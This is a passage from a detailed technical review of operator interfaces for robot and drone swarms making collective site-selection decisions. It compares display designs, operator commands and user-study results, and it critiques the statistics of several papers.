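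The bias-reducing model does not solve this problem, because supporters of near sites can still be counted while they wait in the hub. With the waiting times worked out earlier, a supporter of the near, poor site would spend about 78 per cent of its time in the hub, and a supporter of the far, best site about 34 per cent. Counting every agent in the hub would therefore exaggerate the near site's support about as much as before. Counting only agents that had finished waiting would leave a small bias in favour of the far site.

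### Departures by direction

Crandall and colleagues proposed a display that avoids some of these problems by showing traffic instead of opinions. It draws a ring around the hub and records how many robots leave in each direction. From these counts, the operator can judge where robots are likely to end up without tracking them, which the researchers count as information about the future. They also wanted the hub to use each explorer's speed and direction to calculate when it should be back. If robots that left in one direction repeatedly failed to return, the interface would warn the operator of a probable danger there. The 2017 paper shows this radial display only as mock-ups.

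Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall used a version in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). Their simulated robots have no real-time satellite positioning, and the interface cannot track them once they leave the hub. The ring shows how many robots are leaving and entering in each direction. An indicator beside it shows the best site robots reported in each window of 1,000 time steps, about 14 seconds.

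Traffic that is equal in all directions suggests that the swarm is still exploring. As robots begin to reassess the sites they support, the traffic should concentrate in a few directions. Two directions that stay equally busy for several minutes would point to a deadlock. In the study, 36 participants each supervised 100 robots in three simulations of about 16 minutes, and 14 of the 108 simulations ended without a decision. In some of these, the swarm stayed split between two sites of similar quality. In others, operators kept the swarm from converging by constantly directing robots to one place or to many.

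The ring does not show distance, so traffic to a poor site and to a better one behind it appears in the same direction. Such layouts also make the swarm itself less accurate. When Ashcraft and colleagues placed poorer sites between the hub and the better ones, the swarm's rate of choosing the best site without an operator fell from 95 to 55 per cent. Like a head count, traffic also exaggerates support for near sites, because their supporters make more trips. The study compared degrees of operator influence and the accuracy of site information, but it did not test the ring against another display, so how much the ring helps is unknown.

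### Swarms that measure their own agreement

If the robots could measure how far they agree, the interface would only have to display the result. *Estimation of continuous environments by robot swarms* (2023) describes two options for the designer. The robots can synchronise and determine when the decision has ended, or each can start acting on it at its own time while the swarm continues to seek consensus. The drones' quorum rule lets each agent detect agreement on its own, but no agent holds a count for the whole swarm that an operator could read.

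*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave its robots a shared count of their votes. Twelve small wheeled robots explored an arena and had to agree on the colour of a landmark, which their cheap cameras measured unreliably. Each robot sent reports to a ledger that the robots maintained together. A report carried the robot's identity, a vote and a deposit of reputation tokens. The ledger grouped similar reports into a proposal. Once the deposits on a proposal reached two thirds of the possible total, the ledger decided on it by majority vote, with each vote weighted by its deposit. A higher threshold would let a third of the robots block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would let less than a third force a false decision. In 200 trials, some with as many as four robots attacking, the swarm rejected every proposal that came from the attackers' false observations.

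Anyone with access to the ledger could in principle watch the deposits approach the threshold, which would give an operator a measure of progress based on the swarm's own decision rule. The identities and deposits limit how much weight a robot can gain by reporting often. But the robots can exchange messages only within about 15 centimetres, so one robot's copy of the ledger may be out of date. The experiments did not include an operator, and the robots were estimating a colour, which is simpler than moving a whole swarm to a site.

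In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) found that Kilobots could reach a consensus much as honeybees do. The strength of that consensus depended partly on how densely the robots were packed and how they moved, because both affect whether information can spread beyond a robot's immediate neighbours. A threshold tuned in one setting, such as the 30 per cent in the drone interface, may therefore mean something different when the hub is more crowded or the robots move differently.

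## Drawing support and commitment on the screen

An operator supervising four swarms has no time to read a list of counts for each, so the interface has to draw the hub's estimates in a way that shows at a glance which swarm is close to a choice. Cody and colleagues chose an abstract display that has a box for each hub and each discovered site but shows no drones. Shading and outlines mark the progress of the decision. *Human collective visualization transparency* compares this display with a more traditional one that draws every drone as a moving dot.

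### Boxes, shades and outlines

A map fills the middle of the screen. Panels around it hold the controls, a log of commands, and messages about events such as the discovery of a site. Hubs are numbered I to IV and sites 0 to 15. Each hub box has four quadrants, labelled U, F, C and X for uncommitted, favouring, committed and executing agents.

| Element | How it looks | What the operator can read | What the operator cannot read |
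|---|---|---|---|
| Hub quadrants | White, more opaque when more agents are in that stage | The stage that most agents have reached | Which sites they support |
| Upper half of a site box | Green, more opaque for a higher value | Roughly how good the site is | Whether the estimate rests on two reports or fifty |
| Lower half of a site box | Blue, more opaque for more support | Roughly how large the site's biggest following is | Which swarm the supporters belong to |
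| Blue outline on a site | Appears when support passes 30 per cent | Some swarm may soon commit to the site | How far support is above 30 per cent |
| Green outline on a site | Appears when agents start to move there | The swarm has chosen | How to stop it, since it is too late |
| Pop-up windows | Open with a right click | Support as a percentage, or agents per stage as a number | Whether the numbers are rising or falling |

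The hub box sorts agents by stage, not by site, so it cannot show agreement. The F quadrant is equally bright whether 120 agents support one site or 40 agents support each of three sites. Commitment spreads so quickly that the operator can influence little by the time the C quadrant is bright. The X quadrant also includes agents that are preparing to leave and agents that have already arrived, so it does not mark the moment of departure exactly.

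The blue half of a site box shows the support of whichever swarm favours the site most. The swarms' search areas overlap, so two swarms can reach some of the sites. If 40 per cent of swarm I and 25 per cent of swarm III favour the same site, the box looks the same as it would if none of swarm III favoured it. This hides a conflict that the operator has to prevent. When two swarms choose the same site, the first to arrive takes it and the other returns to its old hub, having used up a decision.

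Left-clicking a hub outlines the sites within that swarm's range, in white if the swarm supports them, yellow if it does not, and red if the operator has told the swarm to abandon them. The amount of support appears only in pop-up windows. A site's window lists its support from each swarm, and a hub's window lists how many of its agents are in each stage. Neither lists one swarm's support for all its sites, so an operator who wants to know the leading site's margin over the runner-up has to open two site windows and compare them.

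### Why opacity is a poor gauge

Opacity mixes the colour of a box with whatever lies behind it. If a box of brightness $C$ covers a map of brightness $B$ with opacity $\alpha$, the brightness on the screen is

$$S = \alpha C + (1 - \alpha) B$$

Suppose the opacity equals the share of support, the box has the maximum brightness of 255, and the map behind it has a brightness of 100. A site with 45 per cent support then appears at about 170 and a site with 40 per cent at 162. That difference is hard to see between two small boxes on different parts of a map. If the map behind the weaker site has a brightness of 113 instead, the two sites look identical.

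People also judge lengths along a common baseline more accurately than they judge shades, and a shade has no scale beside it. With 4 hubs and 16 sites on the screen, the operator sees 48 shaded areas. To notice that support for a site is growing, they have to remember how blue its box was half a minute ago.

Shading shows a site's value better than its support. For value, the operator mostly needs to find the best site within a swarm's range, and the brightest green is a fair guide. But values run only from about 0.7 to 1.0, so a good site may look much like the best one. The operator has to judge support more precisely, because a small lead and a large lead require different actions. *Human collective visualization transparency* recommends colour and opacity for values that need no number, and advises designers to check that people can tell low, medium and high shades apart.

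### Drawing every agent

The traditional display in the comparison, here called the agent display, shows all 800 drones. Uncommitted agents are yellow and favouring agents are green. Committed and executing agents are both blue, so only their movement distinguishes them. The site box is green, with no blue half. The operator judges support by watching the streams of green dots between a hub and a site. The commands and pop-up windows are the same as on the abstract display.

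The dots show things the boxes leave out, such as where a swarm is exploring and how quickly traffic to a site is growing. But they can also make a near site look more popular than it is, because sixty agents spread over 150 metres form a denser stream than sixty spread over 350 metres.

The agent display also needs the position of every drone at all times. An operator who can communicate only with the hub would not have this information, so the comparison in a simulator gave the agent display an advantage that it might not have in the field.

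Earlier studies had not settled whether to draw individual agents or use an abstract display. *Human collective visualization transparency* cites one in which abstract displays did worse than individual agents when operators sent a swarm to a point or steered it away from one. In others, abstract displays did as well or better when bandwidth varied or when people had to recognise the structure of a biological group. The difference makes sense if drawing the agents helps mainly when the task depends on their positions. In a best-of-n decision, the operator needs to know how many agents support each site, and their positions are only indirect evidence of that.

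### The comparison of the two displays

The study combined two groups of volunteers. Twenty-eight people at Vanderbilt University, the same operators Cody and colleagues had tested, used the abstract display. At Oregon State University, 33 people used the agent display, but the researchers excluded four because of software failures and one because of an inconsistent procedure, leaving 28.

Both groups supervised four swarms running the bias-reducing model. Each trial had an easy part and a hard part, each with 16 new sites and lasting about ten minutes. Each swarm was to make two decisions per part. A part ended after eight decisions, or after six if ten minutes had passed. The researchers analysed each operator's first twelve decisions, or 336 decisions for each display.

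Starting 50 seconds into each part, the operators also answered one question a minute, such as whether support for site 1 would decrease, to test their situation awareness. After the trial, they rated their workload and their understanding of the situation. The journal *Swarm Intelligence* published the study in 2021 as *Human collective visualization transparency*. The detailed figures below come from the March 2020 preprint.

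| With the bias-reducing model | Agent display | Abstract display |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Easy decisions correct | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Hard decisions correct | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Mean decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |
| Mean value of the chosen site, on a scale from 67 to 100 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Correct answers about the present | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Correct answers about its meaning | 72.3% | 88.4% |
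| Correct answers about the future | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Overall workload, from 0 to 100 | 62.1 | 57.1 |

Operators with the abstract display made 297 correct decisions, compared with 252 for operators with the agent display, and were about 20 seconds faster on average. The differences in accuracy, decision time and correct answers were all statistically significant. However, the accuracy test treated the 672 decisions as independent observations, although each operator made twelve of them, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. The difference in the value of the chosen sites was small and not significant, so in many of the extra errors with the agent display, the swarm seems to have moved to a site only slightly worse than the best.

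In simulations without an operator, the swarms chose the best site in 73.7 per cent of decisions in the agent-display scenarios and 74.6 per cent in the abstract-display scenarios, so the two groups faced about equally difficult choices. Operators with the abstract display improved on the unaided swarms by about 14 percentage points. Operators with the agent display improved on them by little more than one point overall, and by about four points when easy and hard decisions are taken separately. The preprint reports even the agent-display gain as highly significant, but the test compared single decisions, which were either right or wrong, with averages over ten simulated runs. The result may reflect that difference in the data more than any benefit from the operator.

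Besides seeing different displays, the groups came from different universities and used different screens and software. Half of the Vanderbilt operators had completed a 20-minute trial with the original model before using the bias-reducing one, whereas the Oregon State operators always began with the bias-reducing model. The extra practice may explain some of the gap. Differences in ability are a less likely explanation, since the Oregon State group scored slightly higher on a spatial reasoning test and rated themselves better at video games.

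### Shades or numbers?

The abstract display's largest advantage was in how well operators answered questions, but the boxes may not be the reason. Sixteen of the 24 questions in the pool relied on information in the pop-up windows. For example, an operator had to open the window of a site within range of two hubs to tell which swarms were investigating it. Operators with the abstract display kept the window of the site that the swarm eventually chose open for 31 per cent of the decision, compared with 22 per cent for operators with the agent display, so they may have answered better because they had the numbers on screen for longer.

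The windows also made the abstract display less tidy. It covered about 31 per cent of the screen, against 30 per cent for the agent display, assuming the same monitor for both. All 800 dots together take up about 2.5 per cent of the screen, less than one site window and one hub window combined. The dots may have made some windows unnecessary, because operators could watch a stream form instead of looking up a percentage.

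Overall workload was lower with the abstract display, but not significantly. Mental demand was significantly higher, contributing 23.6 points to the workload score compared with 19.3 for the agent display. The researchers suggest that operators had to work harder to find out what a swarm was doing when they could not watch it. Even so, operators rated their understanding of the swarms higher with the abstract display, at 5.8 out of 7 against 4.9.

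The researchers probably interpreted one of the workload results backwards. The performance item scored 5.1 with the abstract display and 10.7 with the agent display, and they conclude that operators felt they had performed better with the agent display. In the standard version of this questionnaire, however, a high score on that item means that people felt they had done badly. The six items in the preprint also add up to the overall workload, so a higher score on each counts as a greater burden. On that reading, operators with the abstract display were more satisfied with their performance, which also fits their slightly higher answers when asked directly how often they chose the best site.

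The researchers' main argument for the abstract display is that it suits people with different abilities. With the agent display, operators who were better at spatial reasoning answered somewhat more questions correctly (correlations between 0.17 and 0.27), and those with better working memory did better on questions about the future (0.45). With the abstract display, spatial reasoning made no detectable difference, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most operators answered nearly everything correctly, which leaves little variation for any ability to explain. Predicting the course of a decision from moving dots seems to take a good memory, but the study cannot show whether shaded boxes take less of it, because the researchers measured working memory only in the agent-display group.

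### Clicks, and how quickly operators reacted

Operators using the abstract display clicked more in total, about 421 times each compared with 333, and left clicks on sites account for nearly all of the difference.

| Clicks per operator | Agent display | Abstract display |
|---|---|---|
| Left clicks on hubs (select a swarm, show its range) | 108 | 122 |
| Right clicks on hubs (open or close a window) | 31 | 31 |
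| Left clicks on sites (select a site for a command) | 98 | 186 |
| Right clicks on sites (open or close a window) | 97 | 82 |

The preprint reports no significant differences in these clicks. This is hard to reconcile with the averages for left clicks on sites, which are about five standard errors apart. The right clicks show that operators with the abstract display opened and closed site windows less often but left them open longer. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the abstract display did not need fewer interactions.

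How soon operators act when a swarm nears its choice is a more direct test of whether a display conveys progress. The researchers measured the time between a site passing 30 per cent support and the operator ordering the swarm to move there. It averaged 39 seconds with the abstract display and 41 seconds with the agent display, which was not a significant difference. The abstract display's blue outline marks the 30 per cent threshold exactly, and the agent display has no equivalent, yet the outline did not make operators noticeably faster. Some operators may have seen it and deliberately waited.

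The comparison describes the swarms as committing at 30 per cent support and moving at 50 per cent, after which commands have no effect, so an operator can wait only so long before intervening. Under the rule that Cody and colleagues published, which requires a run of 15 matching messages, neither step has a fixed threshold. The outline is therefore a warning that may come early or late, and the display does not show how much time is left between the blue outline and the green one.

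### Abandoning the best site, and abandoning a site twice

Operators often told a swarm to abandon the highest-valued site. On average, 44 per cent of abandon commands targeted that site with the abstract display and 32 per cent with the agent display. In hard decisions the figures were 49 and 42 per cent. The difference between the displays was not significant. Individual operators ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, which suggests that many gave the command only a few times.

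The researchers' explanation is that the green in the abstract display was not conspicuous enough, since it fills only half of the site box, whereas the agent display colours the whole box. Operators also rarely had the numbers in view. When they gave the command, the abandoned site's window was open only 34 per cent of the time with the abstract display and 24 per cent with the agent display. Some of the commands may have been deliberate, though, because an operator who wants to keep two swarms apart may need to make one of them abandon a site that is best for both.

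The other common fault was repeating commands. One command is enough to make a swarm ignore a site for the rest of the decision, but some operators gave it repeatedly, one of them in up to 25 per cent of cases. Lost agents are the likely cause. When a hub moved, a few agents sometimes got lost and never returned to it. Agents receive commands only in the hub, so the lost agents kept supporting the abandoned site. Its window therefore still showed support above zero, and an operator could reasonably conclude that the command had failed. Dots still flying to the site on the agent display could give the same impression.

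The researchers propose that the window show zero support as soon as the operator gives the command, with a red bar over the swarm that has abandoned the site. This would stop the repetition, but it would replace a measurement with what the operator expects to see, and the operator would no longer learn that the swarm had lost some agents. They also propose stating how many agents are lost, which would explain the remaining support without hiding it.

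Operators of the agent display also frequently confused the hubs' Roman numerals with the sites' numbers, so some of their wrong answers may come from misreading a label rather than misunderstanding the decision. Using letters for one and numbers for the other would be an easy fix. Colours on the abstract display have several meanings. Green stands for a site's value, a swarm on the move and a command still in progress, while red marks both an abandoned site and a successfully completed command.

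### Crossing the displays with the decision process

Roundtree and colleagues then asked whether the better display and the better decision process would work best together. They used the same 56 operators and added those operators' results with the operator-driven baseline, in which agents explore and assess sites but do not recruit or inhibit one another. The operator has to use commands to build support for a site and then order the swarm to move. Each operator used both decision processes but only one display.

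| | Agent display, bias-reducing model | Agent display, baseline | Abstract display, bias-reducing model | Abstract display, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 75.0% | 75.3% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Hard decisions correct | 66.2% | 60.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Mean decision time | 4.32 min | 5.67 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
| Correct answers about the present | 58.6% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
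| Correct answers about the future | 65.5% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Mental demand, points of workload | 19.3 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Commands to add support, per decision | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Best site abandoned | 32% | 19% | 44% | 21% |

No combination was best on every measure. The abstract display with the baseline was the most accurate, but each decision took about 80 seconds longer than with the bias-reducing model, which was the fastest. Operators using the baseline, who had to build support themselves, knew more about what was currently happening but were worse at predicting what would happen next. Their advantage was clearest with the agent display, probably because they had caused much of what they saw. A swarm that deliberates on its own tends to move towards a good site, which an operator can anticipate, while what a baseline swarm does next depends largely on commands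 the operator has yet to give.

The mental demand of the bias-reducing model was high only with the abstract display. Operators may need to check a swarm more when it changes its choice unprompted, and the display shows this through slight changes in the shade of boxes, than when it changes mostly on instruction. Operators also abandoned the best site about twice as often with the bias-reducing model as with the baseline, whichever display they used, so the display is not the only problem. The researchers think that four swarms changing at once, with questions interrupting, may also have overloaded the operators, which would help to explain this difference.

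In hard decisions, the display and the process affected each other. Changing from the bias-reducing model to the baseline lowered accuracy from 66 to 61 per cent with the agent display but raised it from 81 to 88 per cent with the abstract one, though neither change was statistically significant. An operator who builds support by command needs to see when there is enough, and the abstract display shows this on the site box through the blue half and the outline at 30 per cent. Operators using the agent display gave 9.6 commands to add support per hard decision, compared with 5.5 with the abstract display. They also kept the chosen site's window open for about half of the decision. This is the best evidence in either study that the blue shading and the outline are useful, although, as in the rest of the comparison, the two groups had different amounts of practice.

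The finding that no combination was best also depends on how the researchers scored the designs. They assessed dozens of measures, including screen clutter, clicks and open windows, and did not weight them by importance. They treated fewer interactions as better, yet with the baseline, operators who made extra clicks on sites tended to decide slightly more accurately. Under this method, a design that leads to better decisions but takes more clicks will always score worse on at least one measure. Despite the mixed overall result, the abstract display did better than the agent display on accuracy and on all three kinds of question, with both decision processes.

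### Changes to the boxes

Most of the proposed changes would move information from the pop-up windows onto the boxes. *Human collective visualization transparency* suggests replacing the four quadrants with a short label such as F8, for a swarm that mostly favours site 8, or adding an arrow from the hub to the most supported site. The site box could also name the swarm supporting it. Roundtree and colleagues suggest printing each swarm's percentage on the site.

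A label such as F8 would correct the hub box's worst omission by naming the site, but it would not show whether the lead is narrow or wide. Adding the runner-up and both percentages, for example "8: 45%, 3: 40%", would show this in little more space. The researchers also recommend showing the swarm's projected state, for instance with a moving border, because the quadrants and shades describe only the present. They had not yet tested any of these ideas. Percentages alone would not let operators see support changing, as the agent display did. A 2024 redesign used progress bars, whose length can show how much support a site has and whether it is growing.

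## Commands that add or remove support

The interface of Cody and colleagues gives an operator who sees a swarm heading for a poor site three commands: investigate, abandon and decide. These change which site agents support, and the agents otherwise follow their own rules. The hub passes each command to the agents inside it, so agents out exploring receive it only when they return. Cody and colleagues wanted each swarm to be able to choose alone, and the operator to be able to take over as much of the choice as the situation required.

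### What each command does to the agents

The Investigate command turns ten uncommitted agents, 5 per cent of the swarm, into supporters of a site that the operator selects. Each repetition adds ten more. Like any other supporters, these agents may later change their commitment, so the site can still lose. The on-screen log marks the command as complete only when ten agents have acknowledged it. The command can add little support late in a decision, when few agents are uncommitted.

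Abandon turns the supporters of a site back into uncommitted agents. It stays in force until the swarm has chosen or the operator cancels it. Supporters who were away lose their preference when they next reach the hub, and the swarm ignores the site from then on. The interface rejects the command only if fewer than two agents favour the site. This threshold is low, because the values on the screen fluctuate early in a decision, when they rest on a few noisy estimates. An operator can therefore rule out a good site because of two bad measurements.

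The Decide command commits two agents, 1 per cent of the swarm, to the selected site. They commit the agents they meet, which commit others in turn, until the whole swarm leaves for the site. The interface rejects the command if less than 30 per cent of the swarm supports the site.

| Command | Agents it changes | Condition | Can the operator cancel it? | What is left for the swarm to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
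| Investigate | Ten uncommitted agents start to favour the site | The site is within the swarm's range | No, but the site can still lose | Any site |
| Abandon | The site's supporters become uncommitted when they are in the hub | At least two agents favour the site | Yes | Any other site |
| Decide | Two agents commit, and commitment spreads from them | At least 30 per cent support | No | Nothing |

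### From a nudge to a takeover

The "decide directly" command changes the fewest agents but has the largest effect, because a committed agent passes its commitment on to others and cannot reverse it. The effect of the "investigate" command depends on how often the operator repeats it.

In the earlier example of a hard decision, 60 agents favour a poor site nearby and 30 favour the distant best site, with recruitment probabilities of 0.21 and 0.15 under the original model. One investigate command for the best site raises its probability to 0.20, and a second raises it to 0.25. But supporters of the poor site are in the hub about twice as often, which these probabilities don't include. By the rough calculation given earlier, the best site would need about 90 supporters to recruit as fast as the poor site, which would take six commands.

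The operator does not have to wait for that. Three investigate commands give the best site 60 supporters (30 per cent), so the operator can use the decide command even though the poor site is still recruiting faster. Alternatively, one abandon command against the poor site frees the nine or so supporters in the hub, and nearly all the others within about a minute as they return. An abandon command moves far more agents than an investigate command, but it does as much damage if the operator has picked the wrong site.

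The 30 per cent condition is meant to stop an operator from deciding before the swarm has explored its surroundings, but it only partly does so. Six investigate commands are enough to create 30 per cent support for the first site the swarm finds, so an impatient operator can take over a decision almost from the start.

### The experiment with 28 operators

Cody and colleagues tested how much of the decision the operator should make. Each of 28 operators supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones in three trials of about 20 minutes, one for each decision process. With the original and bias-reducing models, the swarms could choose on their own. In the operator-driven baseline, the operator had to gather support with the "investigate" command and finish with the "decide" command.

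Each trial required twelve decisions, or 336 for each process across all operators. Half the operators began with the original model and half with the bias-reducing one, and all of them did the baseline last. They had a five-minute introduction. Before each trial, they also practiced for five minutes with two swarms, one facing an easy decision and the other a hard one.

*Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2021. The detailed figures below come from the April 2020 preprint.

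| With an operator | Original model | Bias-reducing model | Operator-driven baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy decisions correct | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Hard decisions correct | 56.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| All decisions correct | 78.6% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Mean time, easy decisions | 2.1 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min |
| Mean time, hard decisions | 4.2 min | 4.7 min | 6.2 min |
| Mean time, all decisions | 3.0 min | 4.0 min | 5.3 min |
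| Commands per minute of a decision | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Investigate commands per minute | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Decide commands per minute | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Abandon commands per minute | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Operators got about 95 per cent of easy decisions right with every process, so nearly all the difference comes from the hard ones. The percentages imply 63 wrong choices in 144 hard decisions with the original model, 29 in 156 with the bias-reducing model and 16 in 139 with the baseline. (The number of hard decisions varies because the researchers set the difficulty only of each swarm's first choice in each half of a trial. After that, it depended on where the hub had moved.)

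The original model was significantly less accurate than the other two. It is less clear whether the baseline was more accurate than the bias-reducing model. Cody and colleagues found no significant difference between them, while Roundtree and colleagues, who applied a different test to the same operators' results, found a significant one across all decisions combined. The difference is 15 correct decisions out of 336, so it is not surprising that the result depends on the test.

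### Slowing down one model and speeding up the other

With the original model, operators slowed hard decisions from 3.2 to 4.2 minutes, while easy decisions took about two minutes with or without an operator. With the bias-reducing model, operators cut hard decisions from 5.8 to 4.7 minutes and easy ones from 4.2 to 3.4. According to the paper's discussion, operators made both kinds of swarm faster, but its tables show this only for the bias-reducing model.

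Cody and colleagues attribute both changes to the operators' commands, and the agents' rules suggest how the commands worked. In a hard decision with the original model, adding supporters to the distant best site makes agents less likely to detect a quorum for the near one, and supporters of the two sites keep turning each other back into uncommitted agents. If the operator tells the swarm to abandon the near site, much of the swarm has to start again. Both commands make the decision take longer, which gives the best site time to gain support.

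With the bias-reducing model, support more often moves towards the best site without help, and the operator can speed up the decision by adding supporters to that site or by using decide once its support passes 30 per cent. Operators gave 0.52 decide commands per decision with this model, with 0.58 in easy decisions and 0.44 in hard ones.

Operators accounted for almost all the correct hard decisions made with the original model. Its swarms got 81 of 144 right with operators, and would have got 10 right at their unaided rate of about 7 per cent. Swarms using the bias-reducing model got 127 of 156 right with operators, and would have got 100 right at their unaided rate of 64 per cent. Operators gave roughly two commands per hard decision with the original model and between two and three with the bias-reducing one, so a command improved accuracy much more with the original model. Even so, the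 original model with an operator was less accurate on hard decisions than the bias-reducing model without one.

With the original model, operators who gave commands more often during a hard decision were more likely to get it right (correlation 0.58), and longer decisions were also more often correct (0.51). These correlations may come partly from swarms that committed to a nearby site before the operator had done anything, since those decisions were short, wrong and free of commands. With the bias-reducing model, how often operators gave commands made no detectable difference.

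### Adding support or closing off a site

Investigate commands made up 70 to 80 per cent of all commands, whichever process the swarms used. Roundtree and colleagues conclude that the most successful strategy was to help a swarm build support for a site rather than stop it from considering one. The evidence supports this, but it is weak except under the original model. Investigate commands were strongly associated with correct hard decisions under that model (0.62) and only weakly under the bias-reducing one (0.20, counting commands per decision). Abandon commands had a weak negative association with accuracy under the original model (−0.13), but operators used them too rarely for the result to mean much.

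After the trials with the two models that decide on their own, however, operators rated abandon as the most effective command, at 6.0 and 6.2 out of 7, and investigate as the least effective, at 5.1 and 4.8. This may be because abandon changes a swarm's course at once, whereas the ten supporters that investigate adds make little visible difference and may soon stop supporting the site. An operator who trusts these impressions would use abandon too readily and so risk removing the best site.

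The researchers also counted interventions, which they defined as abandon commands against a site that at least 10 per cent of the swarm already supported. They interpret these as the operator overriding the swarm's own process. Operators intervened 2.2 times each with the bias-reducing model and 4.8 times with the original, as one would expect if swarms using the bias-reducing model needed less correction.

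The baseline's average of 5.0 has a different meaning because its swarms make no collective choice for an operator to override. A site there has 20 supporters either because that many agents found it or because the operator sent them. Telling the swarm to abandon the site frees those agents for an investigate command elsewhere. A few very active operators also raised the average. One intervened 18 times, while the median was 3.5.

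These counts conflict with the reported number of abandon commands, because every intervention is an abandon command and so interventions cannot outnumber them. Roundtree and colleagues report 0.09 abandon commands per decision for the bias-reducing model and 0.17 for the baseline, or about one and two per operator over twelve decisions, respectively. The most likely explanation is that the counts per decision left out many commands, since the researchers could not link interventions to particular decisions. The comparison between the models may still hold, but the absolute numbers are unreliable.

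### Dividing the work

The baseline shows that people can do all the work of building agreement. On average, an operator got 11.1 of 12 decisions right with the baseline and 10.6 with the bias-reducing model. But with the baseline, the operator gave about 71 commands instead of 29, and the four swarms took about four minutes longer to finish the trial.

With four swarms deliberating at once, the baseline required four or five commands a minute. To issue each one, the operator chooses a command from a menu, selects a swarm and a site, and presses a button. The operator has to select the site again even to repeat a command. Twice as many swarms would presumably need twice as many commands, so an operator would soon run out of time, but Cody and colleagues did not vary the number of swarms.

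The bias-reducing model also does much better when the operator is busy elsewhere. Suppose that an operator attends to a share $a$ of hard decisions, that the other swarms do as well as they did alone, and that a baseline swarm without an operator never chooses correctly. The expected percentage of correct hard decisions is then

$$64.0 + 17.4a \ \text{ (bias-reducing model)}, \qquad 88.5a \ \text{ (baseline)}.$$

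The two are equal at $a = 0.90$, so the baseline does better only if the operator attends to more than nine in ten hard decisions. This calculation is rough, because operators in the experiment were already dividing their attention among four swarms, but it shows why the baseline's small advantage is a weak reason to give the operator all the work. The original model does worse than the bias-reducing one at any level of attention.

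A swarm that makes its own decisions puts the operator under time pressure. On the workload questionnaire, operators gave time pressure 11.6 points with the original model, 10.9 with the bias-reducing model and 7.5 with the baseline, where nothing is final until the operator acts. Operators also predicted the swarm less accurately with the original model, answering 79 per cent of questions about the future correctly, compared with 90 per cent with the bias-reducing model. Swarms using the original model seem to have changed course too quickly to follow.

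Together, the results favour a swarm that searches, gathers support and corrects for distance on its own, with an operator who compares the sites' values and steps in where the swarm is slow or wrong. They also suggest improving the algorithm first. Replacing the original model with the bias-reducing one raised accuracy on hard decisions by 25 percentage points with an operator present, and lengthened decisions by only one minute on average.

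### Fixed order, lay operators and generous drones

Operators always used the baseline last, which favours it. By then they had spent about 40 minutes supervising swarms with the same commands and display, and Cody and colleagues expected this practice to help. They also think it partly explains the baseline's lower workload. The size of the practice effect is unknown. Even with this practice, operators who used the agent display were no more accurate on hard decisions with the baseline than with the bias-reducing model. The comparison between the original and bias-reducing models is more reliable because the researchers balanced their order.

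The rankings that operators gave the three processes at the end should not count as evidence, because they appear to reflect only the order of the trials. Operators ranked the processes for responsiveness, performance and ease of understanding. The published averages and spreads imply that, on each question, all 28 operators gave the baseline the same rank and exactly half gave the original model the higher of the two remaining ranks. This pattern would result if the ranks simply recorded which trial came first, second and third. Roundtree and colleagues also report that these operators found the baseline the most responsive, whereas Cody and colleagues report that they found it the least responsive.

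The operators had a few minutes of training and, as far as the study records, no professional experience of supervising drones. Their average score on a spatial reasoning test was 10.9 out of 24, almost the same as the 10.8 for an earlier group of 636 people. Operators with higher scores did better on hard decisions with the original model (correlation 0.36), but the researchers found no such link for the other two. Skilled operators might therefore narrow the gap between the models and avoid some of the common mistakes, such as telling a swarm to abandon its best site.

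The simulation makes the slower processes look more practical than they would be with real drones. Many commercial drones can fly for 25 minutes, which would be enough for eight decisions of average length with the original model, six with the bias-reducing model and four with the baseline. In the simulation, the only drawback of a long deliberation was the time it took. With real drones, it could leave a swarm without enough charge to reach the site it had chosen.

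Communication matters even more for the commands. Cody and colleagues acknowledge that fast-moving drones have trouble exchanging messages directly, and the small ground robots used in laboratories for this kind of work communicate over less than 25 centimetres, compared with 30 metres in the simulation. Decide would probably suffer most from poor contact, because it relies on two agents to start a chain that reaches the other 198. If those two met few others in the hub, the swarm would keep deliberating while the operator believed it had decided.

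## Progress bars and previews of a command's effect

With the abstract display, an operator had to send a command and then watch the shades on the map to see its effect. In August 2024, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams presented a redesign at a robotics conference in their paper *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*. A bar on each hub fills as the swarm approaches a decision, and a preview shows the likely effect of a command before the operator sends it. The task stayed much the same, with four swarms of 200 simulated drones and the same three commands.

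The researchers built two versions of the preview to find out whether operators benefit from more detailed predictions. The Simple version marks a planned command as helpful, neutral or harmful. The Informed version predicts how far the command would move the swarm and how likely the swarm is to end up at the best site.

### A bar on each hub

The new icon replaces the four quadrants of the old hub box with a vertical bar and, in the bottom left corner, the number of the leading site. The yellow part of the bar shows the share of the swarm that favours that site. A dotted line marks 50 per cent, or 100 of the 200 agents. According to the paper, agents start to commit at that level. An orange part then grows with the share of committed agents. When it also reaches 50 per cent, the agents start moving to the site.

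In the earlier example of a swarm with 90 agents for site A, 50 for B, 20 for C and 40 uncommitted, the icon would show an A and a yellow bar at 45 per cent, just short of the line. On the old display, an operator had to open a window to see this. The bar also lets the operator watch support grow towards the line. The icon still omits the runner-up, so the two swarms compared earlier, one split 45 to 40 per cent and the other 45 to 5, would look the same.

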